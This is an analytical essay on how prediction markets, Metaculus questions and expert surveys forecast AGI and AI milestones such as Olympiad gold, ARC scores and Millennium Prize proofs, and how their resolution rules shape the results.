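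Few people were trading on it by then. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, 504 people had traded about $78,000 in total, and only $9,139 was available to absorb new bets. Under the same rule, the 2024 contract had attracted $907,000, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, and the 2025 contract $358,000.

Kalshi has a broader contract that covers any company. Its rules, given in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, are much more specific about which wording counts. The company must "explicitly state" that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. A private company qualifies if Kalshi can verify that it exists and at least two of the listed news sources have covered its business or financing. In June 2026, the price implied a 64%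 chance before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

The 71% is 27 points higher than the April price for an announcement by OpenAI before 2030. Traders therefore saw a substantial chance that another company would claim AGI and OpenAI would not. A small company with little reputation to lose could make the claim to attract investors, and the contract would pay out without anyone testing its system.

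These prices are forecasts of what companies will say. The chance of an announcement combines two possibilities, that a company has AGI and says so, and that it doesn't have AGI but says so anyway:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Suppose one trader gives OpenAI a 50% chance of building AGI before 2030, an 80% chance of announcing it if it does, and an 8% chance of falsely claiming it if it doesn't. Another trader gives AGI only a 10% chance, with the same 80% chance of an announcement if OpenAI builds it but a 40% chance of a false claim if it doesn't. Both should pay 44 cents for the Kalshi contract, so you can't tell from its price which trader's AGI forecast is closer to the market's.

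The prices for later years also look more like a forecast of what companies will say than of AI progress. They imply a 19% chance that a company will announce AGI in 2029 if none has by the start of that year, but only a 7% chance for 2030 if none has by the start of 2030. There is no obvious reason for AI progress to slow so sharply in 2030, but companies may have stopped using the term by then. Few people may also have traded on the latest date.

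### Why a company might speak or stay silent

Until April 2026, OpenAI had a contractual reason to claim AGI. Its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended once it was judged to have reached AGI, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). One reported version of the agreement set the threshold at systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. On 27 April, the two companies changed the terms so that payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. This removed a financial reason to claim AGI, but it also made a claim less risky, because Microsoft would no longer lose those payments if it left the claim unchallenged.

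Fortune (2026) reported the view that technology companies like the term "AGI" because it is ill-defined, which makes it easy to build hype by claiming progress towards it.

If OpenAI formally announced AGI, people would also check the claim. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-6 Astra's launch materials included many test results, but Tech Trenches noticed that they omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A claim of AGI might also strengthen the case for regulation. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

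OpenAI can get some of the publicity of declaring AGI without making a formal claim. Brockman ended the Astra briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". But when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler recounts.

A forecast of whether a company will call its model AGI can depend very little on the technology. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI at 1%, and they didn't need to know much about GPT-5 to do so, because OpenAI had never made such a claim about a model. Manifold's version of the question was still at 9% in July 2025, but only 12 people had traded on it.

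### A panel of experts and superforecasters

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system can cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition is much harder to meet than a summary such as "90% of non-physical tasks" suggests.

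The word "every" matters most in this definition, because an AI that outperformed the best accountants, programmers and lawyers would still not qualify if it could do only 80% of the tasks in one other occupation. The definition excludes robotics, though, so it's easier to meet than the strong AGI question in that respect.

The panel includes computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. When the panel started in 2025, people working on AI policy were the largest group of experts, with 119 members, compared with 76 each from computer science and industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer separately.

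The experts' median of 2050 assumes that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, an outcome they gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057. These overall figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

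The panel's vote also adds some delay, because half of its members have to notice that AGI exists and agree that it meets the definition. Some forecasters may also have answered the simpler question of when AGI will exist. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that people probably misread a different LEAP question that asked them to predict the panel's later opinion. The LEAP team reworded its document but maintained that the problem didn't affect its main findings.

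### What each rule would do with Jensen Huang's statement

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released Astra, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and the Nvidia chips OpenAI used to train it. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

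Marcus also questioned Huang's financial motives, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang's post promised that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would soon be running, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Huang's post doesn't help settle the Metaculus questions, because he didn't develop Astra and gave no results for the tests those questions use. It doesn't meet the criteria of the Turing test market either. The answer to the LEAP question would change only if he persuaded half the panel.

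Marcus's complaint about corporate fiat applies directly to Kalshi and Polymarket, because their contracts require only a company's claim. Huang's post still wouldn't satisfy them, because he doesn't represent OpenAI and Kalshi's broader contract requires a company to say that it has itself achieved AGI.

An earlier remark by Huang came closer to meeting that rule. In March 2026 he said "I think we've achieved AGI" on Lex Fridman's podcast (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). Fridman had described AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last forever. "Achieved" is one of the words Kalshi accepts. By "we", Huang probably meant the AI industry, but he could also have meant Nvidia.

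Brockman's comments are a harder case for Polymarket, though "no" is the better reading. OpenAI's president said at a company briefing that he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches. He was giving a personal opinion, and he avoided a formal declaration when asked. OpenAI's official account didn't use the term AGI at all, The Next Web reported. A trader could still argue that credible reporting supported a "yes", because Brockman is surely an official representative and Axios's headline attributed "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI. The contract seems to have stayed open after his remarks, since Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), published on 7 September, still discussed what bettors expected OpenAI to announce before 2027.

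The answer would probably be "no" under a rule based on "industry experts", but that would depend on who counted as an expert. Huang is a leading figure in the industry. Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, by contrast, have a ten-point list that includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. The research firm Forrester argued that parts of the list describe superintelligence. Forrester's own definition requires learning, collaborating and building tools, and by that standard it decided that AGI had arrived but was "just barely competent".

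### The forecasts side by side

| Question | What has to happen | Who decides | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI | One system can pass four tests | Administrators, or a vote if people dispute the result | Median September 2027 | By July 2026 |
| Metaculus, strong AGI | One system can pass four harder tests, including robotics | Administrators or a committee | Median November 2030 | By July 2026 |
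| Manifold, *AGI when* | An AI could pass a high-quality Turing test | Manifold | Average 2036 or 2046 | Copies dated March and May 2026 |
| Manifold, weak AGI by the end of 2025 | The creator and most industry experts think so | The creator | 29% | March 2025 |
| Manifold, AGI before 2026 | An AI learns and solves problems much like a human | Unclear after the creator left | 5% | April 2025 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi, from OpenAI's statements | 15% before 2027, 44% before 2030 | April 2026 |
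| Kalshi, any company | A company explicitly says it has AGI | Kalshi, from company and news sources | 71% before 2030 | June 2026 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or its representative announces AGI | UMA token holders, if people dispute the result | 12% before 2027 | June 2026 |
| LEAP | An AI outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation | More than half of the panel | Experts' median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

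### Different definitions or different people?

Definitions probably account for more than half of the spread. The Manifold markets are good evidence because they draw on similar traders. In spring 2025, the chance of AGI by the end of that year was 29% in one market and 5% in another. The two Kalshi contracts on announcements before 2030 were 27 points apart, although their prices were from different months.

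Forecasts from different people can be much closer when they use nearly the same rule. Kalshi and Polymarket were only three percentage points apart on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. But anyone who notices a large gap between the prices can make money by trading on both sites, so this isn't a clean comparison of two crowds.

LEAP allows a better comparison because different groups answer identical questions. Experts and superforecasters were three years apart on AGI. The groups also forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

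In June 2026, the Metaculus median for strong AGI was February 2033. This comparison uses that median because it was recorded closer to LEAP's survey than the table's median of November 2030. LEAP's experts reach an overall 50% chance in about 2057, roughly 24 years later. If Metaculus users differ from LEAP's experts by three to nine years on the same question, the choice of forecasters explains between an eighth and three-eighths of the gap.

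The true share could be higher. The public and the superforecasters differed by nine years on a milestone only a few years away, and disagreements may grow for more distant ones. Experts also disagree a good deal among themselves. Across all of LEAP's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. A panel with more of the experts who expect fast progress could therefore give a much earlier date under the same definition.

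A reasonable guess is that a third of the gap between platforms' forecasts comes from who is forecasting, and most of the rest comes from how each platform defines AGI and who judges whether that definition has been met. A firmer estimate would require the same people to answer several platforms' questions at the same time.

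## Do narrower milestones avoid the problem?

Narrower milestones avoid only part of the problem. When a question is about one exam, test score or theorem, people argue less about what the event is, but they still argue about who has to confirm it, which version of the test counts and which date to use. A question can also resolve without dispute when forecasters can no longer learn much about AI from the event.

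### One exam, several verdicts

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students have two days to solve six problems, worth seven points each. The experimental models from OpenAI and Google that reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both scored 35 out of 42. That was just enough for gold. Google worked with the contest's organisers, while OpenAI ran its attempt alone, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

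The best-known wager on such a result was between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for an AI competition. They bet credibility instead of money, so the winner's later forecasts would deserve more weight.

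Manifold's market on the bet would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In a comment there, Christiano explained what he would accept. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. It had four and a half hours for each day's problems and would get no partial credit. Its developers had to choose the system before seeing the problems, and they couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. They could grade the answers themselves if their conclusion was defensible. If they made the attempt within a week of the contest, he would generally trust that they hadn't adjusted the system since.

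The July results almost certainly meet these conditions. OpenAI announced its score three days after the exam and said its model had worked within the normal time limits. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, so the ban on partial credit made no difference.

Even so, the market depended on what the two men would say. One commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought OpenAI's announcement didn't yet count but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. The commenter also reported that the market had jumped to 93%. Another thought the announcement satisfied Yudkowsky's original wording, which was about the "technical capability existing by end of 2025".

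One trader on Manifold had already refused to bet because that wording seemed to allow an attempt months after the contest. Solutions appear online almost the next day, the trader argued, so any new model would have seen them by December, and the market's outcome would depend on whether two people thought the test was fair. Christiano preferred "built before the IMO" because it avoided judgement calls about what a model had seen, but he said it would be "not crazy" for Yudkowsky to claim victory on a late attempt.

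Traders also disagreed about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano said on Manifold that he would judge only the 2025 contest. A similar Metaculus question about the informatics olympiad, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), resolved to 3 February 2025, when no contest was taking place. The date matches that of an OpenAI paper reporting that the company's o3 model had reached the gold standard on the previous year's problems, so the Metaculus question was probably resolved using an old exam, which Christiano did not allow.

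### When the public has to be able to use the model

Questions about publicly available models had a different outcome. OpenAI did not plan to release anything with the same mathematical ability for several months, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no" on 29 July. Its standard for public access was lenient, requiring only that some people outside the lab could run the model. One trader pointed to a new paper in which researchers had got much better results from a public model through careful prompting. The market's creator rejected it, objecting that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. The creator joked that with enough help of this kind any model could solve all six problems, because you could put the solutions in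 the prompt and ask it to repeat them.

The headline of Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* can be read two ways. If the public must have access to the model when it takes the exam, the July results don't count. If a later release is enough, the question could resolve to the date of the exam or the date of the release, which might be months apart. Only 15 people had forecast on it by March 2025. A stricter and more popular Metaculus question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), was still open in October 2025. The July results couldn't resolve it because neither company had published its model.

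### When the named source never reports a win

The real-money contracts had a different problem. The rule for Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* covered "any AI" that got a gold medal, but it named two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, that were both for AI systems developers share publicly. OpenAI and Google each had a system that reached the gold standard, but they hadn't shared them, so neither system qualified. Months later, "no" last traded at 99.9 cents.

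Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in 2021, when he called the Grand Challenge's open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction fail even if the technology existed. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets.

| Question | Extra condition | Position after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, gold by the end of 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges it | Price rose to 93% |
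| Manifold, publicly accessible model | Outsiders can run the model before the contest | Resolved "no" |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | Developers share the model | Still open in October |
| Polymarket, gold in 2025 | One of two named competitions shows a win | "No" at 99.9 cents |

Another market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, had none of these extra conditions, and its mathematics option resolved "yes" within days.

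Polymarket kept the same sources for 2026. In June, before that year's contest, "yes" traded at 82 cents in Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*. An August copy of the page shows "yes" at between 15% and 22%, and includes a commentary reporting that several AI systems had scored full marks. The price had apparently fallen after AI did better than ever. Traders may have realised that the sources would never confirm a win, or noticed that the Olympiad gives medals only to people. However, they had traded only about $10,000 in total, so a few of them could have caused the whole fall.

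### Which score on which test?

A benchmark score looks even easier to check than an exam result. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The question resolved to 20 December 2024.

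OpenAI and ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced two scores for o3 that day. o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Only the second score is above 85%, so the resolution must have been based on a run that exceeded the cost limit.

The choice of puzzles mattered too. OpenAI ran o3 on a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize uses to test companies' models but doesn't publish. ARC Prize's main cash award required 85% on a separate private set, with strict limits on computing and no internet access. The best entry under those rules in 2024 scored 55.5%. A forecaster who assumed that "85% on ARC" meant winning the award would have been far off on the date. But only four people had forecast on the Metaculus question, so few were affected.

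The measure a question relies on can also change before the question resolves. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into a single index, rebuilt its index in October 2026. Suppose an index is the average of ten tests and a model scores 68. If the company replaces three tests on which the model scored 95 with harder ones on which it scores 35, the average falls to 50, although the model hasn't changed. A question about when any model will reach 70 would then resolve much later.

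The question's author could specify the old version of the index, but the company may stop running new models on it, leaving no data to resolve the question. If the author uses whichever version is current, forecasters must predict how the company will change its index as well as how AI will improve. Either way, the outcome may again depend on the judgement of Metaculus administrators.

Faults in a benchmark have a similar effect. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of MMLU, the knowledge test in the strong AGI question, and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors, such as a wrong answer key or more than one correct answer. In virology, more than half did. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore have scored below the 75% that the strong AGI question used to require in each subject. Correcting the answers would help, but administrators would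 then have to decide whether an old model that passed under the corrected answers had passed on the day of its original test.

### Which company has the best AI model?

Polymarket regularly offers contracts on which company has the "best" AI model. The contracts use Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same prompt. The site turns the votes into a score for each model.

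Under the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, the winner was the company with the highest-scoring model on the site at noon, New York time, on 31 October 2025, with "style control" off. Style control statistically adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more accurate. If two models tied, the company that came first in alphabetical order would win, so Google would beat xAI.

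The site's default ranking had style control on. A visitor who simply opened the leaderboard could therefore see a different company in first place from the one that would win the October contract. By December, Polymarket also had a contract that used the default ranking, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*

In an invented example, company A's model scores 1,460 without style control and company B's scores 1,452. Style control lowers A's score to 1,448, because its answers are long and full of lists, and leaves B's unchanged. A is first under the October rule and B under the December one. Both rules are clear, but a reader who sees only "best AI model" in a headline can't tell which one applied.

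A lead of this size means very little in any case. On the site's scale, the model with the higher score should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in points. A lead of 8 points corresponds to winning about 51.2% of the time. Models that companies keep to themselves don't appear at all, so OpenAI's experimental Olympiad model couldn't have affected a contract in July 2025.

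Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* also has a rule for outages. If the leaderboard website is down, the contract stays open until the site returns, and resolves from another, unspecified source if it never does.

Only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts end in a vote by UMA token holders, a company spokeswoman said in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. This low rate suggests that most contracts have rules clear enough to apply, but not that the rules measure what the contracts' headlines describe.

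### A proof is not a prize

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

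It took one day to establish that the proof was correct, but a prize will probably take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, including this one. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires that a suitable journal or other outlet publish the solution, that at least two more years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. The institute judges acceptance from things like articles, conferences and awards, then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people to examine the solution.

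If a journal published Alpöge's proof on 1 January 2027, the earliest date for an award would be 1 January 2029. The Clay Mathematics Institute can relax its requirements for the publisher or change its rules, but it seems in no hurry to do so. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, defended both the principles behind the rules and the "unhurried" evaluation. In the only case so far, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his prize in 2010.

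This delay matters for Kalshi's contract on the next award, which pays out only if the institute officially announces a prize, according to the terms in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* Someone who predicted in June 2026 that AI would solve one of the problems within months, and bought "before 2028", would have been right about AI but still almost certainly lose the bet.

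The contract also requires "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". In September 2026, OpenAI's mathematicians announced that AI agents had settled a different prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The agents showed that the equations can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The Clay Institute accepts a solution to this problem in either direction, but traders could disagree about whether the blow-up meets a requirement like Kalshi's. Some could call it a disproof because it shows that smooth solutions don't always exist, while others could call it a positive proof because the official problem lists breakdown as one of the statements a mathematician may prove. The institute could therefore award the $1 million while traders were still arguing over whether Kalshi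 should pay.

An older Polymarket contract, *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025*, would also have paid out if the institute announced that someone had solved a problem, without awarding the prize. The institute's December statement would be a hard case under that rule. It called the announcement of a verified proof historic but described a long struggle still to come before people understood the proof, which probably falls short of declaring the problem solved.

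### Who proved it?

Questions about AI and mathematics often limit how much humans can help. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work towards the right setting but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. At OpenAI, mathematicians directed 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes. Whether an AI "solved" either problem depends on how much weight the criteria give to a person's choice of approach.

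| Question | What has to happen | Position after the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* | OpenAI is first to make a valid proof public | Should be "no", because Anthropic's came first |
| Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* | A prestigious journal publishes a proof | "Human-AI collaboration" fits best, once a journal publishes it |
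| Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* | AI is the principal solver, and a journal publishes the work | Arguable, but needs no Clay award |
| Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) | AI works independently, and a journal publishes the work | Probably doesn't count, because Alpöge guided the work |

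An earlier Manifold market, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, had a much weaker condition. An AI had to write out a proof by the end of 2025, but a human could have discovered it. The Clay Institute also had to accept the proof as a prize solution, so even an AI that found its own proof and had a computer check it would have had to wait for the institute's decision.

Journal publication is an awkward condition for a proof of 17 million lines. Referees normally read an argument to decide whether it's correct. Several independent programs have already checked every step of this proof, but no human yet fully understands it. A journal might reasonably want a shorter version first, which could delay publication for reasons unrelated to whether AI found a proof.

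A simple private bet avoided these problems. Zvi recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that in December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. Zvi also reports that real-money traders gave better than even odds that someone would resolve P versus NP, another prize problem, before 2028. Those odds make sense only if the contract pays out for a proof rather than for the prize, because under the Clay Institute's current rules, an award before 2028 would require a solution published in a journal before 2026.

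### What a clear result is worth

People can agree that an event happened without agreeing on what it shows about AI. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the Olympiad results revealed little about progress in AI. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had managed.

In 2022, Christiano had worried that a gold medal could depend on whether a year's problems happened to suit machines, so he made a separate prediction about the hardest problem. By his definition, the hardest problem in 2025 was the sixth, which neither model solved. Both predictions were specific, but they measured different things, so the same exam counted against his prediction about gold and in favour of his prediction about the hardest problem.

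In March 2025, three months after the ARC question resolved, ARC Prize released a harder version of the test. The version of o3 that OpenAI later sold to the public scored only a few per cent on it. The December resolution was still correct, but anyone who had treated 85% on the original test as a sign of general reasoning had to explain why that reasoning didn't carry over to similar puzzles.

In mathematics, people moved on to harder tests. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* argued that an Olympiad gold wouldn't mean AI had beaten humans at mathematics, because proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities. The objection was fair in July 2025, but AI has since proved one of the most famous theorems.

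People now disagree about what that proof means. Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers that possibility, but also one in which AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A precise question about the theorem can establish when it was proved, but not which of these views is right, so it remains uncertain whether the proof matters for the things people hoped it would predict.

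## How accurate have crowd forecasts of AI progress been?

No AGI forecast has been scored yet, but on short-term questions about AI, crowds have done better than chance and worse than on most other subjects. Their largest misses since 2021 have been on test scores and mathematics, where their forecasts were far too low. They have also overestimated some things, such as the growth of computing power and public concern about AI.

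### Metaculus's record up to 2023

Metaculus and the AI Index, a Stanford project that collects data on AI, ran a forecasting tournament from December 2018 to December 2019 with 100 questions and about 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports a Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by 2020. Lower scores are better, and this is well below the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. But many questions were still open, and the ones that resolve first may be the easiest.

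*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found that 64 of the 259 AI questions on Metaculus had resolved. Forecasts often drift to 1% or 99% once the answer is obvious, so Dillon used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. On 41 yes/no questions about whether some development would happen, the crowd's Brier score was 0.203. It had expected about 17 of the developments to happen, but only 11 did. Someone who said 27% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.196, though nobody could have known that figure in advance. The crowd's general optimism cancelled out whatever it knew about which developments were more likely.

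If the questions were independent and the crowd's probabilities were right, there would be 11 or fewer successes only about 2.5% of the time. But the questions weren't independent, since a slow year for AI holds back many developments at once, and Dillon called the evidence weak. The 16 questions with numerical answers instead suggested that the crowd was overconfident in both directions. Eight results showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower, but only two fell within the middle half of the crowd's range, where about eight should have.

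Date questions are harder to score fairly because a question about a distant event can resolve soon only if the event comes early. Seven of 41 had resolved, six of them early, but that would be expected even if the crowd did not underestimate AI. Dillon therefore also checked the five events that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, and found that only two had happened.

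By 2023, critics were calling Metaculus's AI forecasts close to chance. Metaculus (2023) responded in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* by analyzing 64 yes/no questions and 88 questions about dates or quantities. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes/no questions, while the critics' figure of 0.237 came from a smaller set of questions. Even good forecasters score poorly on uncertain questions. For example, someone who gives a 30% probability to events that happen 30% of the time averages 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities as its community would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

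That's a fair defence, but a calibrated crowd can still be uninformative. A forecaster who always says 29% or 71%, and is right about the odds, gets a Brier score of 0.207. The site's average across all subjects was about 0.13. On the 13 AI questions with a Metaculus community prediction from a year before resolution, that prediction scored 0.254, no better than always saying 50%. The crowd did better on dates and quantities. Using a measure that averages the Brier scores for every possible cut-off, it scored 0.096, against 0.172 for someone who spreads probability evenly over the scale.

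The errors form a clearer pattern when grouped by subject. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines a contest with cash prizes that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved, and the forecasts showed no overall bias towards faster or slower progress. But the crowd's forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of AI papers. Some of the measures in the second group have little to do with AI, such as a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations.

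### A forecast three years late

In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on Hypermind, a site where forecasters earn money for accuracy. They predicted the best AI score on each of four tests in June of every year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool per test. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems from Steinhardt's own group. The best program at the time scored 6.9%, and the crowd predicted 12.7% for June 2022.

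Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the crowd predicted 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the crowd's probability distributions. Progress was a little faster than forecast on a video test, but a little slower on recognising images altered to fool the program.

Hypermind limited how wide a probability distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made some misses look worse. But Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast of MATH scores from Samotsvety, which used software without that limit. The score AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

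Google published the MATH result, from its language model Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. Had it published a day later, the best score on the due date would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) warn about near misses like this in *Forecasting AI Progress* and prefer to work with probabilities for every date, which makes the exact day of publication matter little. The crowd had predicted a little over 50% for June 2025, so it expected roughly Minerva's score, but three years later.

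Forecasters did better the next year. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd about level with Steinhardt, and puts Hypermind last because the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's range. Steinhardt placed two groups from another tournament between them, with AI experts ahead of superforecasters. That part of the ranking is weaker because the other tournament had no questions about 2023. Steinhardt instead judged its forecasts for 2024 against what the Metaculus crowd then expected, which assumes that the crowd was right.

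### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

The other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained their reasons to teammates and revised their forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much, despite incentives to do so.

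By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
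| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad forecast makes a simple Brier example. The event happened, so the outcome counts as 1:

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

The worst possible score is 1. One bad score doesn't prove that 2.3% was an unreasonable forecast, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but weaker than four independent misses would be. All four outcomes depended on language models getting better, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have missed all four.

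Some superforecasters had also missed the news of Minerva's result on the MATH benchmark. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had reached by the summer of the tournament. They may have run out of time to update, and they later raised their forecasts.

The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So a general tendency to underestimate technological progress doesn't by itself explain their low AI forecasts.

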